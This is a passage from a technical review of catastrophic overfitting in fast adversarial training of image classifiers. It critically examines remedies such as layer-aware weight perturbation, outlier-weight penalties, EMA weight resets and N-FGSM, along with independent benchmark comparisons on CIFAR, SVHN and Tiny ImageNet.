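There is good evidence that the ConvergeSmooth penalty itself prevents the collapse. On CIFAR-100, Zhao and colleagues varied γ_max while keeping its ratio to γ_min fixed, and training collapsed when γ_max was above 0.09. This does not prove that smoothness protects the network. In another CIFAR-100 test, at 12/255, the best AutoAttack score came with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, which leaves only the clean-loss term. When a batch's clean loss is too high, reducing that term amounts to training on both clean and attacked images. The extra clean training could explain some of the benefit, and adding a constant amount of it to FGSM-RS would be a useful comparison.

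On Tiny ImageNet, however, training collapsed with the clean term alone (w₁ = 0), so Zhao and colleagues raised w₁ from 0.3 in steps of 0.2 until training became stable. The right settings therefore depend on the dataset, as they do for GradAlign and ZeroGrad.

### Which layers change most?

Limiting all the weights may be unnecessary if the collapse starts in one part of the network. In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for such a part in a PreAct ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM-RS at 16/255. They added random noise to the weights of layers 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17, one layer at a time, and measured how much the loss changed.

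The early layers changed much more than the later ones. When robustness peaked, the early layers were less sensitive to noise than the later layers. As the collapse began, they were the first to become more sensitive, and afterwards they were the most sensitive.

Lin and colleagues also computed the singular values of each layer's convolution kernels, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input. In the early layers, the large singular values nearly tripled during the collapse. Similarly, in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network, one noise-sensitive filter grew much larger than the others.

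Lin and colleagues removed weights from layers 1 to 5 of a collapsed network to find out what the large weights do. Removing small weights had almost no effect. Removing the largest 10% lowered accuracy under FGSM by 22 percentage points and raised accuracy under PGD to 2.65%. Removing large weights from layers 14 to 17 had less effect. Lin and colleagues concluded that the large early weights form "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which protect the network against the single-step attack without making it robust to stronger ones.

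The drop in FGSM accuracy supports this, but the rise in PGD accuracy is weak evidence of recovered robustness. Always predicting one class would score 10%, so 2.65% could mean that the damaged network responded less to its input. Removing weights at random from the early layers also lowered FGSM accuracy, from 26% to 6%, and slightly raised PGD accuracy. Pan's test is another reason for caution, because restoring the most-changed weight arrays recovered only a small part of the lost robustness.

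### Perturbing the early layers

Lin and colleagues' remedy, LAP (layer-aware adversarial weight perturbation), disturbs the weights during training so that the network can't rely on such shortcuts. For layer l, it shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\nu_l=\lambda_l\,\|w\|\,\frac{\nabla_w\ell}{\|\nabla_w\ell\|},\qquad \lambda_l=\beta\left(1-\left(\frac{\ln l}{\ln(L+1)}\right)^{\gamma}\right)$$

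Here w denotes the weights, L is the number of layers, β sets the overall strength of the shift, and γ controls how quickly it shrinks from one layer to the next. With 17 layers and γ = 1, the relative size of the shift is β in the first layer, 0.44β in the fifth and 0.02β in the last.

The trainer computes the FGSM perturbation and the weight shift from the same backward pass. It then computes the loss on the attacked images with the shifted weights and updates the weights from there. Lin and colleagues say this adds no computational burden. By the counting method used for GradAlign, the extra weight gradient would raise FGSM from 5 to 6 operations per layer, which is a small increase.

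Rather than limiting weight movement, LAP increases it, especially in the early layers, because it never reverses its shifts to the weights and they accumulate. Yet Lin and colleagues report that LAP prevents the collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that large weight movement is harmful in itself. Any protection must come from where the weights end up, because training favours weights for which a small shift barely changes the loss.

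*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* quotes an accuracy for LAP of 19.55% under AutoAttack at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, with 63.73% standard accuracy. This shows that LAP can work at a large radius, but not that its focus on early layers is the reason. Showing that would require LAP to outperform an equally strong perturbation spread evenly over all layers.

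### The collapse as a backdoor

An attacker plants a backdoor by adding a trigger pattern to some training images, and the network behaves normally until the pattern appears. "Unlearnable" datasets similarly protect images from unwanted use by adding a faint pattern to every training image that helps predict its correct label. A network trained on them learns the patterns and classifies clean images badly.

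Mengnan Zhao and Lihe Zhang, who also worked on ConvergeSmooth, place catastrophic overfitting in the same family in the 2026 backdoor paper. They propose that the FGSM perturbation contains a weak trigger for the correct class. This resembles Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' experiments with added class patterns, except that here the pattern comes from the attack.

Zhao, Zhang and their co-authors first compared the signs of the input gradients that FGSM uses for different classes. At 16/255, these signs differed clearly between classes in a stable network but overlapped after the collapse. They infer that a separate pathway through the network had come to dominate the input gradient. The overlap seems to conflict with the trigger idea, since perturbations that reveal the class should be easier to tell apart. They respond that the trigger is only a small part of each perturbation.

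A second experiment targeted the trigger directly. The researchers kept a running average m_y of the gradient signs s for each class y and added this term to the training loss:

$$-\alpha\,\|s-m_y\|_2$$

The term rewards signs that differ from the class average, so it should discourage any pattern shared across the class. It prevented the collapse for FGSM-RS and FGSM-MEP with two types of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised the final AutoAttack accuracy of FGSM-RS from 0.00% to 14.76%.

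This would be strong evidence for triggers if the term affected nothing else, but it may have other effects. The sign function is flat almost everywhere, so the term as printed provides almost no gradient for training. The code presumably uses a substitute, such as the gradient before its sign is taken. That would change the input gradients more generally, as GradAlign does, and could prevent the collapse whether or not there is a trigger.

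### Penalising outlying weights

The same group found that a few weights in collapsed networks lie unusually far from the typical value in their layer. They added a penalty on these outliers, summed over the convolutional layers:

$$\sum_l\sum_{w\in W_l}\exp\!\left(\frac{|w-\bar w_l|}{\bar w_l+\alpha}-\eta\right)|w-\bar w_l|$$

W_l is the set of weights in layer l, and w̄_l is the average of their absolute values. The constant α, here 0.00001, avoids division by zero, and η is 10. The penalty multiplies a weight's deviation by about 0.0003 at a distance of 2w̄_l, about 1 at 10w̄_l and about 148 at 15w̄_l, so it barely affects ordinary weights but strongly discourages extreme ones. It limits the values that individual weights can reach, not the size or direction of each update.

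On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, all three FGSM-RS runs and all three FGSM-MEP runs collapsed without the penalty. With it, none collapsed, and final AutoAttack accuracy was 15.70% for FGSM-RS and 22.21% for FGSM-MEP. The best FGSM-RS result, 15.72%, was almost four points below the score quoted for LAP, but its standard accuracy was about ten points higher.

The researchers compared the penalty with two simpler limits, averaging three runs for each. An ordinary ℓ2 penalty, which discourages large weights in general, did not stop the model from losing robustness late in training. Clipping the outlying weights at the same threshold as the penalty helped somewhat, but training remained unstable and could collapse again.

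The ℓ2 result suggests that the choice of weights to penalize matters. The clipping result is harder to explain if outlying weights cause the collapse, since clipping removes the most extreme ones more strictly than a penalty does. Clipping may disrupt training because it is abrupt. Alternatively, outliers may be mostly a symptom of the collapse, and the gradual penalty may help by changing how the rest of the network learns.

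Tests on unlearnable data give some support for a link between the two failures. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 without adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 images with added class patterns and measured its accuracy on clean images.

| Strength of the pattern | Ordinary training | With the outlier penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 17.50 | 86.71 | 86.95 |
| 6/255 | 10.05 | 86.48 | 86.89 |
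| 8/255 | 9.85 | 46.57 | 86.32 |

The penalty almost matched adversarial training for the two weaker patterns and took less than half the time. It did much worse at 8/255, and the researchers suggest this may be because a network can learn a strong pattern without outlying weights. The penalty helps with both problems, which is consistent with a shared cause, but a general restraint on extreme weights could also help with two unrelated failures.

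### Repair by fine-tuning

Defenders often remove a backdoor by briefly training the network on clean data. The researchers tried the same approach when a network collapsed at 16/255, training it for one epoch on unaltered images and then resuming fast adversarial training. They compared several ways of choosing which layers to retrain or reset. The table shows how many of three runs they classed as stable.

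| One-epoch repair | FGSM-RS | FGSM-MEP |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain all layers | 3 | 3 |
| Retrain only the early layers | 0 | 1 |
| Reset the early layers, freeze them and retrain the rest | 3 | 1 |
| Reset the early layers and retrain everything | 3 | 3 |

Retraining all layers gave a final AutoAttack accuracy of 15.11% for FGSM-RS and 20.15% for FGSM-MEP, so a network can still become robust after a collapse. If only the early layers were at fault, retraining them alone should have worked better, but one epoch may have been too short to change them enough.

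The researchers also say that the collapse tends to return after fine-tuning, even though they classify many of these runs as stable. The most likely explanation is that they repeated the fine-tuning each time the collapse returned. Fine-tuning moves the weights away from the collapsed state once but doesn't limit the updates that follow.

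## Can averaging the weights prevent or undo the collapse?

A trainer can restore weights from before the collapse instead of fine-tuning the collapsed network. Many training programs already keep a running average of the weights, and Pan's 2026 preprint on weight drift proposes copying that average into the network whenever robustness drops. All four of the main CIFAR-10 runs with this rule stayed robust, but only one needed a reset. The rule failed with plain FGSM training.

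### The exponential moving average

After each batch, the trainer mixes a little of the network's current weights θ into the exponential moving average (EMA), written θ̄:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta+(1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The decay τ is slightly below 1. Suppose τ is 0.9 and a weight has been at 1 for a long time. If the weight jumps to 2 and stays there, its average goes to 1.10, then 1.19, then 1.27. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) used a decay of 0.9995, which makes the average change much more slowly. It would reach only 1.05 after 100 batches and 1.17 after an epoch, and would take about three and a half epochs to reach 1.5.

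Averaging the weights evens out the noise from training on random batches. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, found that the averaged network did better than the one with the current weights throughout an ordinary training run on CIFAR-100. They also found that a very slow average causes problems with batch normalisation, a kind of layer that rescales values inside the network using their mean and standard deviation. These stored statistics no longer fit the averaged weights, and accuracy breaks down until the trainer recomputes the statistics. Pan's averaged networks had the same problem, scoring no better than chance until Pan recomputed the statistics on 4,096 training images.

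### Averaging alone

Averaging can make adversarial training more robust when there is no collapse. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, PGD training on CIFAR-10 scored 44.33% under AutoAttack without averaging and 50.49% with it. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) had already reported such a gain and suggested combining averaging with fast training.

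An ordinary exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights can't prevent a collapse. It can only preserve a robust copy of the model for a while, and in Jia and colleagues' FGSM-RS run, that copy lost its robustness too.

The average can affect training only if the trainer copies it back into the network. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (2020) proposed doing this after every epoch. Morales-Brotons and colleagues tried regularly resetting the network to the average in ordinary training and saw no benefit, because noisy updates soon undid the improvement. Pan's resets have a different purpose, since they happen only when robustness has dropped.

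### Watching a collapse every 100 batches

Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 and saved the current weights and their EMA every 100 batches. The network collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. In the run Pan describes in detail, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% between two consecutive checkpoints, while standard accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The EMA kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44–46% and a cosine of at least 0.75 throughout.

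The collapse affected some images earlier than others. Of the validation images that the network had classified robustly, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image did. From the start, the network had favored the correct class over the runner-up by a smaller margin on these images. The images failed in a similar order in a second, independently trained network.

To see what separated the robust weights from the collapsed ones, Pan moved in a straight line from the EMA to the current weights:

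$$\theta(\alpha)=\bar\theta+\alpha\,(\theta-\bar\theta)$$

The interpolation gives the EMA at α = 0 and the current weights at α = 1. Pan interpolated between 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after, and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every line. On the six lines from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy lost 69–77% of its value, with most of the drop beyond α = 0.6.

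Pan concluded that the weights had drifted in a direction that matters greatly for robustness but hardly at all for the training loss.

### Why a flat loss gives no force back

Let L be the training loss, R the robust accuracy and v a direction in weight space. Pan calls v "blind" if

$$|L(\theta+\alpha v)-L(\theta)|\le a\,\alpha \quad\text{and}\quad |R(\theta+\alpha v)-R(\theta)|\ge b\,\alpha,$$

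with b much larger than a. Gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weights along v by

$$-\eta\,\langle\nabla_\theta L,\,v\rangle$$

on average, and the first inequality limits the size of this movement to ηa. If a is close to zero, training barely pushes the weights in either direction along v, however much robustness depends on it.

A made-up network has two weights, u and s. Its training loss is (u − 3)², and the network is robust only while s is between −1 and 1. The gradient moves u towards 3 but has no effect on s. If noise moves s by 0.1 in a random direction at each step, s will typically be about 1 away from its starting point after 100 steps. The network can therefore lose its robustness without any change in the training loss, and the gradient won't move s back into range.

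Pan adds two more propositions. The first is that the average does not accumulate the drift, provided the drift has no persistent bias towards one side. The second is that copying the average back is therefore safe, because it removes the drift and barely changes the training loss. Pan states all three propositions informally, without proofs.

### Problems with the drift account

The proposition about averaging assumes that the drift is stationary, meaning that its typical size stays the same over time, which contradicts its claim that the drift's mean square grows in proportion to the number of steps. If s wanders as in the example, a plain average of its past positions wanders too. The average's mean square is about a third as large, but it also grows in proportion to the number of steps. An EMA follows such a drift after a delay instead of cancelling it.

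The exponential moving average (EMA) lags behind the current weights, which could explain much of what Pan observed. The last checkpoint comes about 600 batches after the collapse, when only a quarter of the EMA comes from collapsed weights. If the weights jumped to a new position and stayed there, the EMA would need five to eight epochs to move 60–80% of the way to that position, the range where most of the robustness disappeared.

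The longer records from Pan and Yao's benchmark are mixed. On CIFAR-10, 11 runs collapsed. The EMA collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of them and stayed robust until the end of training in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, the EMA collapsed 1 to 29 epochs later in all nine runs that Pan could check. Averaging may have resisted the drift in the seven CIFAR-10 runs, but the EMA could also have stayed robust because the current weights collapsed late in training or later recovered.

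The proposition assumes an unbiased drift, but the detailed measurements come from plain FGSM training, where Pan says the drift has a persistent bias that eventually drags the average along. These measurements therefore can't support the proposition. A persistent bias also means that something is pushing the weights towards collapse, not just that nothing is pulling them back.

The training loss may be less flat than the 7.5% figure suggests. The benchmark uses soft labels that, in the standard form, give the correct class a probability of 0.64 and each other class 0.04. With these labels the loss can't fall below 1.44, and a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30. If Pan measured the loss with the same labels, a 7.5% change from a loss of 1.9 would be about 0.14, a sixth of the range between 1.44 and 2.30. Starting each line at the EMA could also hide an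 improvement, because the EMA may have a lower loss than the current weights had just before they collapsed.

Networks sometimes recover without help. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) tested an FGSM-RS network every ten batches near the end of a 30-epoch run that had seemed stable. They found that its robustness had dropped suddenly and come back within a few batches. They think that the random start sometimes lets FGSM find adversarial examples again, so that training can restore the lost robustness. If so, minimizing the training loss can sometimes move the weights back to a robust solution.

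### Drift or one large update?

The weight-drift account differs from the hypothesis behind ZeroGrad, which attributes the collapse to sudden large weight updates. The length of an update is a poor guide to its effect on the loss. In the two-weight example, moving s by 10 leaves the loss unchanged, while moving u by 1 from its best value raises the loss from 0 to 1.

Many small updates can also add up to a large change. Seventy-five updates of length 0.1 move the weights by 7.5 if they all point the same way, but typically by only about 0.9 if their directions are random. This would explain how a run with gradient clipping could still collapse, since clipping limits the length of each step but not the total distance. Pulling the weights towards earlier values, or resetting them, limits that distance.

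The two accounts are compatible, because a single large update could also move the weights in a blind direction. Golgooni and colleagues measured only once per epoch, so their measurements can't distinguish between the accounts, and Pan doesn't report the length or direction of individual updates.

### The reset rule

Pan's rule, called a guard, works as follows:

1. After each epoch, measure the network's accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 images held out from training.
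2. Subtract the result from the best one so far.
3. If the difference is more than 8 percentage points, replace the weights with their EMA and continue training.
4. Wait at least three epochs between resets, and make no more than five in total.

The benchmark already runs this PGD-10 test to choose the final checkpoint, so the rule adds almost no computation. A weaker test could miss the collapse. When one of Pan's FGSM networks collapsed, its accuracy under an attack with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%.

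The rule reacts to a collapse but doesn't predict it. Pan searched the epoch-by-epoch records for early warnings, such as growing fluctuations, but found them in only 3 of 11 collapses.

Pan chose the threshold from earlier observations. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, but it dropped by at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch of every collapse.

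### A base method that keeps the average robust

A reset helps only if the average is still robust when the trainer needs it. Pan therefore designed a training method to go with the rule, with this loss:

$$\text{CE}(z,y)+\frac{\gamma}{B}\,\|Z-Z'\|_*+m\,\|z-z'\|_2^2$$

Here z and z′ are the class scores for a clean image and its attacked version, Z and Z′ contain the scores for a batch of B images, and CE is the cross-entropy loss with soft labels. The nuclear norm in the second term comes from NuAT. The third term penalises each image's change separately. On CIFAR-10, γ rises to 4 and m rises to 2.5 during training.

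The first term uses only clean images, so the network has to become robust through the two penalties. The attack starts by moving every pixel up or down by ε/2 at random, then takes one FGSM step. Each batch needs three forward passes, on the starting point, the attacked image and the clean image. A full run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass fast methods and about two hours for PGD training.

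Pan argues that comparing the attacked image with the attack's starting point leads to gradient masking, although it would take less computation because the network has already computed an output there. FGSM computes its gradient at the starting point and moves away from it, so the network can lower such a penalty by flattening its output along the attack's path. The gradient then becomes a worse guide to adversarial examples elsewhere in the ball. As the attack weakens, the penalty becomes easier to satisfy, which encourages more flattening. The clean image is a better reference point because it stays the same throughout training and has a known label.

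Pan says that this feedback destroyed the network's robustness, but the preprint's results are inconsistent. One run with the penalty anchored at the starting point scored 49.85% under AutoAttack, less than a percentage point below the final method. LAW's penalty compares the same two points, and networks trained with it showed signs of mild masking but did not collapse. Pan's argument is plausible, but the masking doesn't seem inevitable.

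### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows AutoAttack accuracy (%) for the base method with and without the reset rule.

| Seed | Without resets | With the reset rule | Resets made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stayed robust | 50.19 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.57 | 50.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.48 | 50.61 | 3 or 4 |
| 3 | stayed robust | 50.60 | 0 |

(The preprint's text gives three resets for seed 2, while its table gives four.)

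Two of the four runs collapsed without the rule and none did with it, but the resets can have prevented only one of those collapses. The rule never triggered a reset in the seed 1 run, so that run avoided collapse for some other reason. Pan notes that even adding measurements during training can change the sequence of random numbers, and therefore which seeds collapse.

The rule might not have helped seed 1 anyway. In the version that collapsed, accuracy under PGD-10 on the held-out images stayed at about 59% until the end, so no threshold would have triggered a reset. Accuracy under PGD-50 on the test images was only 25.6%. Pan believes the network had memorised the distribution of the held-out images. Gradient masking could also explain the gap, since the two figures come from attacks of different strength.

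With so few runs, luck could explain much of the result. If half of all runs collapse and the rule does nothing, four runs in a row would all survive one time in sixteen. Pan calculates that zero collapses in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%, at 95% confidence.

The rule also failed in a trial outside the main results, where the network collapsed five times in 31 epochs, used up its resets and ended at 7.54%. Pan's claim that the method removed the collapse in every run therefore applies only to the main comparison.

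### Which part of the rule matters?

Pan varied the rule to find out what protects the network. Each row shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Reset after a drop of more than 8 points | 50.61 |
| Same seed, reset after a drop of more than 10 points | 7.94 |
| One reset at epoch 18, without monitoring | 49.99 |
| Change the training loss instead of resetting | 7.05 |
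| Continuous pull towards the EMA, weaker | 50.45, 50.29, 50.39, 7.14, 50.11 |
| Continuous pull towards the EMA, stronger | 8.15 |

The first two runs were identical up to epoch 18. The lower threshold detected the drop in the next epoch, while the higher one triggered a reset one epoch later. Pan says that collapsed weights had contaminated the average by then. But one more epoch replaces only about 17% of the average, so if this explanation is right, the base method's EMA stays usable after a collapse for much less time than the plain FGSM measurements suggest.

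Lower thresholds were much safer. Four runs with a threshold of 5 points scored between 50.43% and 50.72%. A threshold of 3 caused unnecessary resets, but its three runs still scored between 49.90% and 50.54%. An unnecessary reset therefore does little harm, while a late one can ruin the run, which is a good reason to set the threshold below 8.

Pan takes the reset at epoch 18 as evidence that the average, rather than the monitoring, protects the network. The result does show that one well-timed reset can be enough. But the reset changed the course of training just before the collapse, and that change alone might have avoided the collapse by chance. Resetting to an ordinary checkpoint from an earlier epoch would show whether averaging adds anything, but Pan doesn't report that comparison.

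The continuous pull acts every eight batches:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta_a\,\max(0,\,\Delta-c)\,(\theta-\bar\theta)$$

Here Δ measures how far the network's predictions on attacked images differ from the EMA's, c is the largest difference allowed before the pull starts, and ηₐ sets the pull's strength. At ηₐ = 0.05, the pull ruined the only run Pan reports. Pan attributes this to the pull also holding back useful changes to the weights. At 0.02, four of five runs did about as well as with resets. In the fifth, robustness declined slowly and Δ never became large enough to trigger the pull. The evidence against a continuous pull is therefore weaker than the 8.15% suggests. A trigger based on robust accuracy might have caught the slow decline.

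### Where resets don't help

Resets did not fix plain FGSM training. With the reset rule, it reached 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one percentage point more than the 37.28% that Pan and Yao got by choosing the best checkpoint of the averaged weights. When the number of resets was not limited, the rule made 68 in 100 epochs because the averaged weights kept getting worse too. The continuous pull ended at 0.00%.

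Another version of the base method, with strong penalties but only two forward passes per batch, also failed. Its averaged weights never became stable enough to return to, and all three runs ended below 8% despite the resets.

The rule made no resets in any of the main runs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, so the AutoAttack scores of 27.15% and 20.47% measure the base method alone. The base method needed new settings for each dataset. With γ at 4, the value used on CIFAR-10, one run on CIFAR-100 ended at 11.20% and one on Tiny ImageNet at 7.80%, so Pan lowered γ to 1.25 and 1, respectively.

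Li and colleagues had more success with plain FGSM by briefly changing the attack. They tested the network on a batch of validation images every 20 batches, and if robust accuracy had dropped by more than ten points, they trained with PGD-10 for the next 20. Training still collapsed several times but recovered each time. This supports part of Pan's account, because PGD examples make the training loss depend on the lost robustness again, which supplies the missing force back towards it. It also suggests that a network can recover without returning to earlier weights if the collapse is detected quickly enough.

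As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated Pan's drift measurements or tested the reset rule. Pan is also an author of the benchmark that supplied the training protocol and the comparison scores. The code is public, so other researchers could test the rule with more seeds.

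## Where do these remedies fail in independent comparisons?

Most of the scores given so far come from each method's inventors, and tests by other groups are less favourable. MultiGrad collapsed at moderate radii, and ZeroGrad kept little robustness at large ones. GradAlign held up better, but N-FGSM, which has no smoothness penalty, matched it in about a third of the time. The two broadest comparisons come from groups promoting their own methods, so each is independent only for the methods its group didn't invent.

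### N-FGSM: more noise and no clipping

FGSM-RS clips its perturbation to the ℓ∞ ball after the attack step. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Make Some Noise* that this clipping lets the random start reduce the attack's contribution. Suppose ε is 8/255 and the random start raises a pixel's value by seven brightness levels. If the gradient also points upwards, the attack step would add ten more, but clipping limits the total increase to eight. The attack then contributes only one level, and it would contribute even less if the noise were stronger.

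N-FGSM treats the noise as data augmentation instead. The noisy image becomes the new starting point, and the attack takes its full step from there:

$$x' = x+\eta+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x+\eta,y;\theta)\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{U}\big([-k,k]^d\big)$$

The default settings are k = 2ε and α = ε. At ε = 8/255, the noise can move a pixel by 16 brightness steps and the attack by another eight. A training pixel can therefore end up 24 steps from its original value, while the test attack can move it by at most eight.

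The amount of noise affects whether training collapses. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a step of 1.25ε, robust accuracy fell to 0.00% when the noise magnitude k was 0.5ε, but reached 49.68% when k was ε. Lengthening the step to 1.5ε without adding more noise made training collapse again. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gave similar results, so the shape of the noise distribution seems unimportant.

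N-FGSM's larger perturbations reduce standard accuracy only slightly. At a radius of 8/255, N-FGSM classified 80.58% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 81.90% for GradAlign. Random noise raises the loss much less than a change of the same size along the gradient, so the network can tolerate a lot of it. But noise alone gave no significant robustness at larger radii, so N-FGSM still depends on the FGSM step.

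It is less clear why the noise prevents the collapse. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the input-space loss surface and found it about as straight with N-FGSM as with GradAlign. They suggest that strong noise smooths the surface indirectly, which fits older theory linking noisy training to a smoothness penalty. But they made these plots at the end of training, when any method that had avoided a collapse might have a fairly straight surface.

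### Testing the methods at many radii

De Jorge and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 and a WideResNet28-10, which has 28 layers and about ten times as many filters per layer as a standard network of its type. They used radii from 2/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and up to 12/255 on SVHN. They trained for 30 epochs, or 15 on SVHN, with three seeds per setting.

The table shows the smallest radius, in units of 1/255, at which at least one run failed. The tests covered only even-numbered radii, and "none" means no run failed up to the largest radius tested.

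| Dataset and network | FGSM-RS | MultiGrad | ZeroGrad | GradAlign | N-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10 | 14 | none | none | none |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8 | 12 | none | none | none |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 6 | 6 | none | none | none |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 8 | 12 | none | none | none |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 8 | 12 | none | none | none |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 6 | 8 | none | 6 | none |

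Some of the "none" entries required tuning. De Jorge and colleagues searched for the best share of gradient entries for ZeroGrad to remove at every radius and on every dataset. Their result shows that a safe value exists, but it doesn't show that a user would know it in advance. They also strengthened GradAlign's penalty for the WideResNet on CIFAR-100.

N-FGSM needed its own adjustments. The noise was raised to 3ε for the ResNet-18 on SVHN at 12/255 and to 4ε for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. The attack step was shortened to 8/255 for the WideResNet on SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255.

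Avoiding a collapse doesn't guarantee much robustness. These are average accuracies under PGD-50-10 for the ResNet-18, in per cent:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiGrad | 47.29 | 16.35 | 25.96 | 0.00 | 11.49 | 0.00 |
| ZeroGrad | 47.08 | 13.06 | 25.87 | 7.30 | 35.93 | 14.14 |
| GradAlign | 48.14 | 26.64 | 25.80 | 13.62 | 43.85 | 23.62 |
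| N-FGSM | 48.12 | 27.67 | 26.46 | 14.34 | 45.63 | 26.13 |
| PGD-10 | 51.33 | 32.22 | 28.55 | 16.59 | 53.95 | 37.65 |

The methods score similarly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the radius most papers use, but ZeroGrad falls far behind at larger radii. On SVHN at 12/255, it scores 14.14%, which is lower than the nearly 20% a network would score by always predicting the most common digit.

MultiGrad's robust accuracy at large radii varies widely between runs, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10 at 14/255, it averaged 9.55% with a standard deviation of 13.5 points, consistent with one run at about 29% and two at zero. The results at 16/255 are consistent with two runs at about 25% and one at zero. Because the larger radius appears to have had fewer failures and there were only three seeds, the exact radius at which MultiGrad starts to fail is uncertain.

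The SVHN results also contradict the lead over GradAlign originally reported for MultiGrad at 8/255. Golgooni and colleagues reported 43.66% for MultiGrad, but they tested the best version of each network. De Jorge and colleagues tested the network at the end of training, after most MultiGrad runs had collapsed.

N-FGSM and GradAlign also scored almost the same under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with 44.36% and 44.11% at 8/255 and 19.00% and 18.40% at 16/255. At 16/255, both scored more than eight points lower than under PGD, and PGD-trained networks showed a similar drop of 7.6 points in Zhao and colleagues' tests. PGD-50-10 therefore seems to be a weaker test than AutoAttack at 16/255 in general, and the large drop in GradAlign's original results is probably not a sign of masking caused by its penalty.

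The multi-step method PGD-10 still beat N-FGSM by about three points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and by more than eleven on SVHN at 12/255. PGD-2, also a multi-step method, beat N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 49.58%, but some of its runs collapsed at 14/255 and above.

De Jorge and colleagues also tested Kim and colleagues' remedy, which looks for misclassified points partway along the FGSM step. On CIFAR-10, it reached only 33.01% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 1.88% at 16/255. Checking twice as many points didn't prevent the collapse at large radii. Shrinking the FGSM-RS perturbation by random amounts worked better and took less computation. These results support the idea that a fixed perturbation size contributes to the collapse, but suggest that varying the size matters more than finding the right one.

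### GradAlign with a wider network on SVHN

De Jorge and colleagues could not find competitive GradAlign settings for the WideResNet on SVHN when ε was 6/255 or above. With the published penalty strength, the networks gave nearly every image the same label. Some or all runs still failed in this way with a 25% stronger penalty, a shorter attack step of 0.75ε, or both.

Here the network learns too little, which is the opposite of catastrophic overfitting, where it fits the attack too well. Robust accuracy at 6/255 averaged 39.53%, with a standard deviation of 14.89 points. Those figures are consistent with two successful runs at about 50% and one run whose network always predicts the most common digit. The 8/255 figures are consistent with one successful run at about 38% and two that failed in the same way. At larger radii, every run seems to have failed.

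The good runs were only about three points behind N-FGSM, so the penalty doesn't always ruin training here. De Jorge and colleagues say further tuning might solve the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion gradually increased the radius at the start of their SVHN runs to prevent this kind of failure, so one option is to make that increase slower or longer.

### The threefold difference in cost

N-FGSM computes two gradients per batch, the same number as FGSM, and adding noise takes almost no time. De Jorge and colleagues used the threefold slowdown that Andriushchenko and Flammarion had measured for GradAlign, which means GradAlign takes three times as long as N-FGSM.

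Pan and Yao's later FastAT Benchmark also found GradAlign slower than N-FGSM. It took 2.9 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 times as long on Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images. A full PGD-10 training step computes 11 gradients, 5.5 times as many as an N-FGSM step. De Jorge and colleagues say PGD-10 takes ten times as much computation, but their ratio covers only the attack and leaves out the weight update.

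### The FastAT Benchmark

Papers on fast adversarial training often use different networks, schedules and data augmentation, so their scores are hard to compare. In April 2026, Pan and Yao published the FastAT Benchmark to remove these differences. They rewrote more than twenty methods in one codebase and trained each with three seeds for 100 epochs. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreAct ResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet, with no outside data.

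All methods use the same learning-rate schedule and soft labels. Pan and Yao also average the weights in every method except one version of PGD training. They hold back 1,000 training images (2,000 for Tiny ImageNet), measure PGD-10 accuracy on them during training, and keep the checkpoint with the highest score.

The table gives training times and percentage accuracy (with standard deviations) under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The last row comes from Pan's later preprint, which uses the same protocol with four seeds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and three on Tiny ImageNet.

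| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Minutes, CIFAR-10 | Hours, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 14.87 ± 3.77 | 33 | 2.3 |
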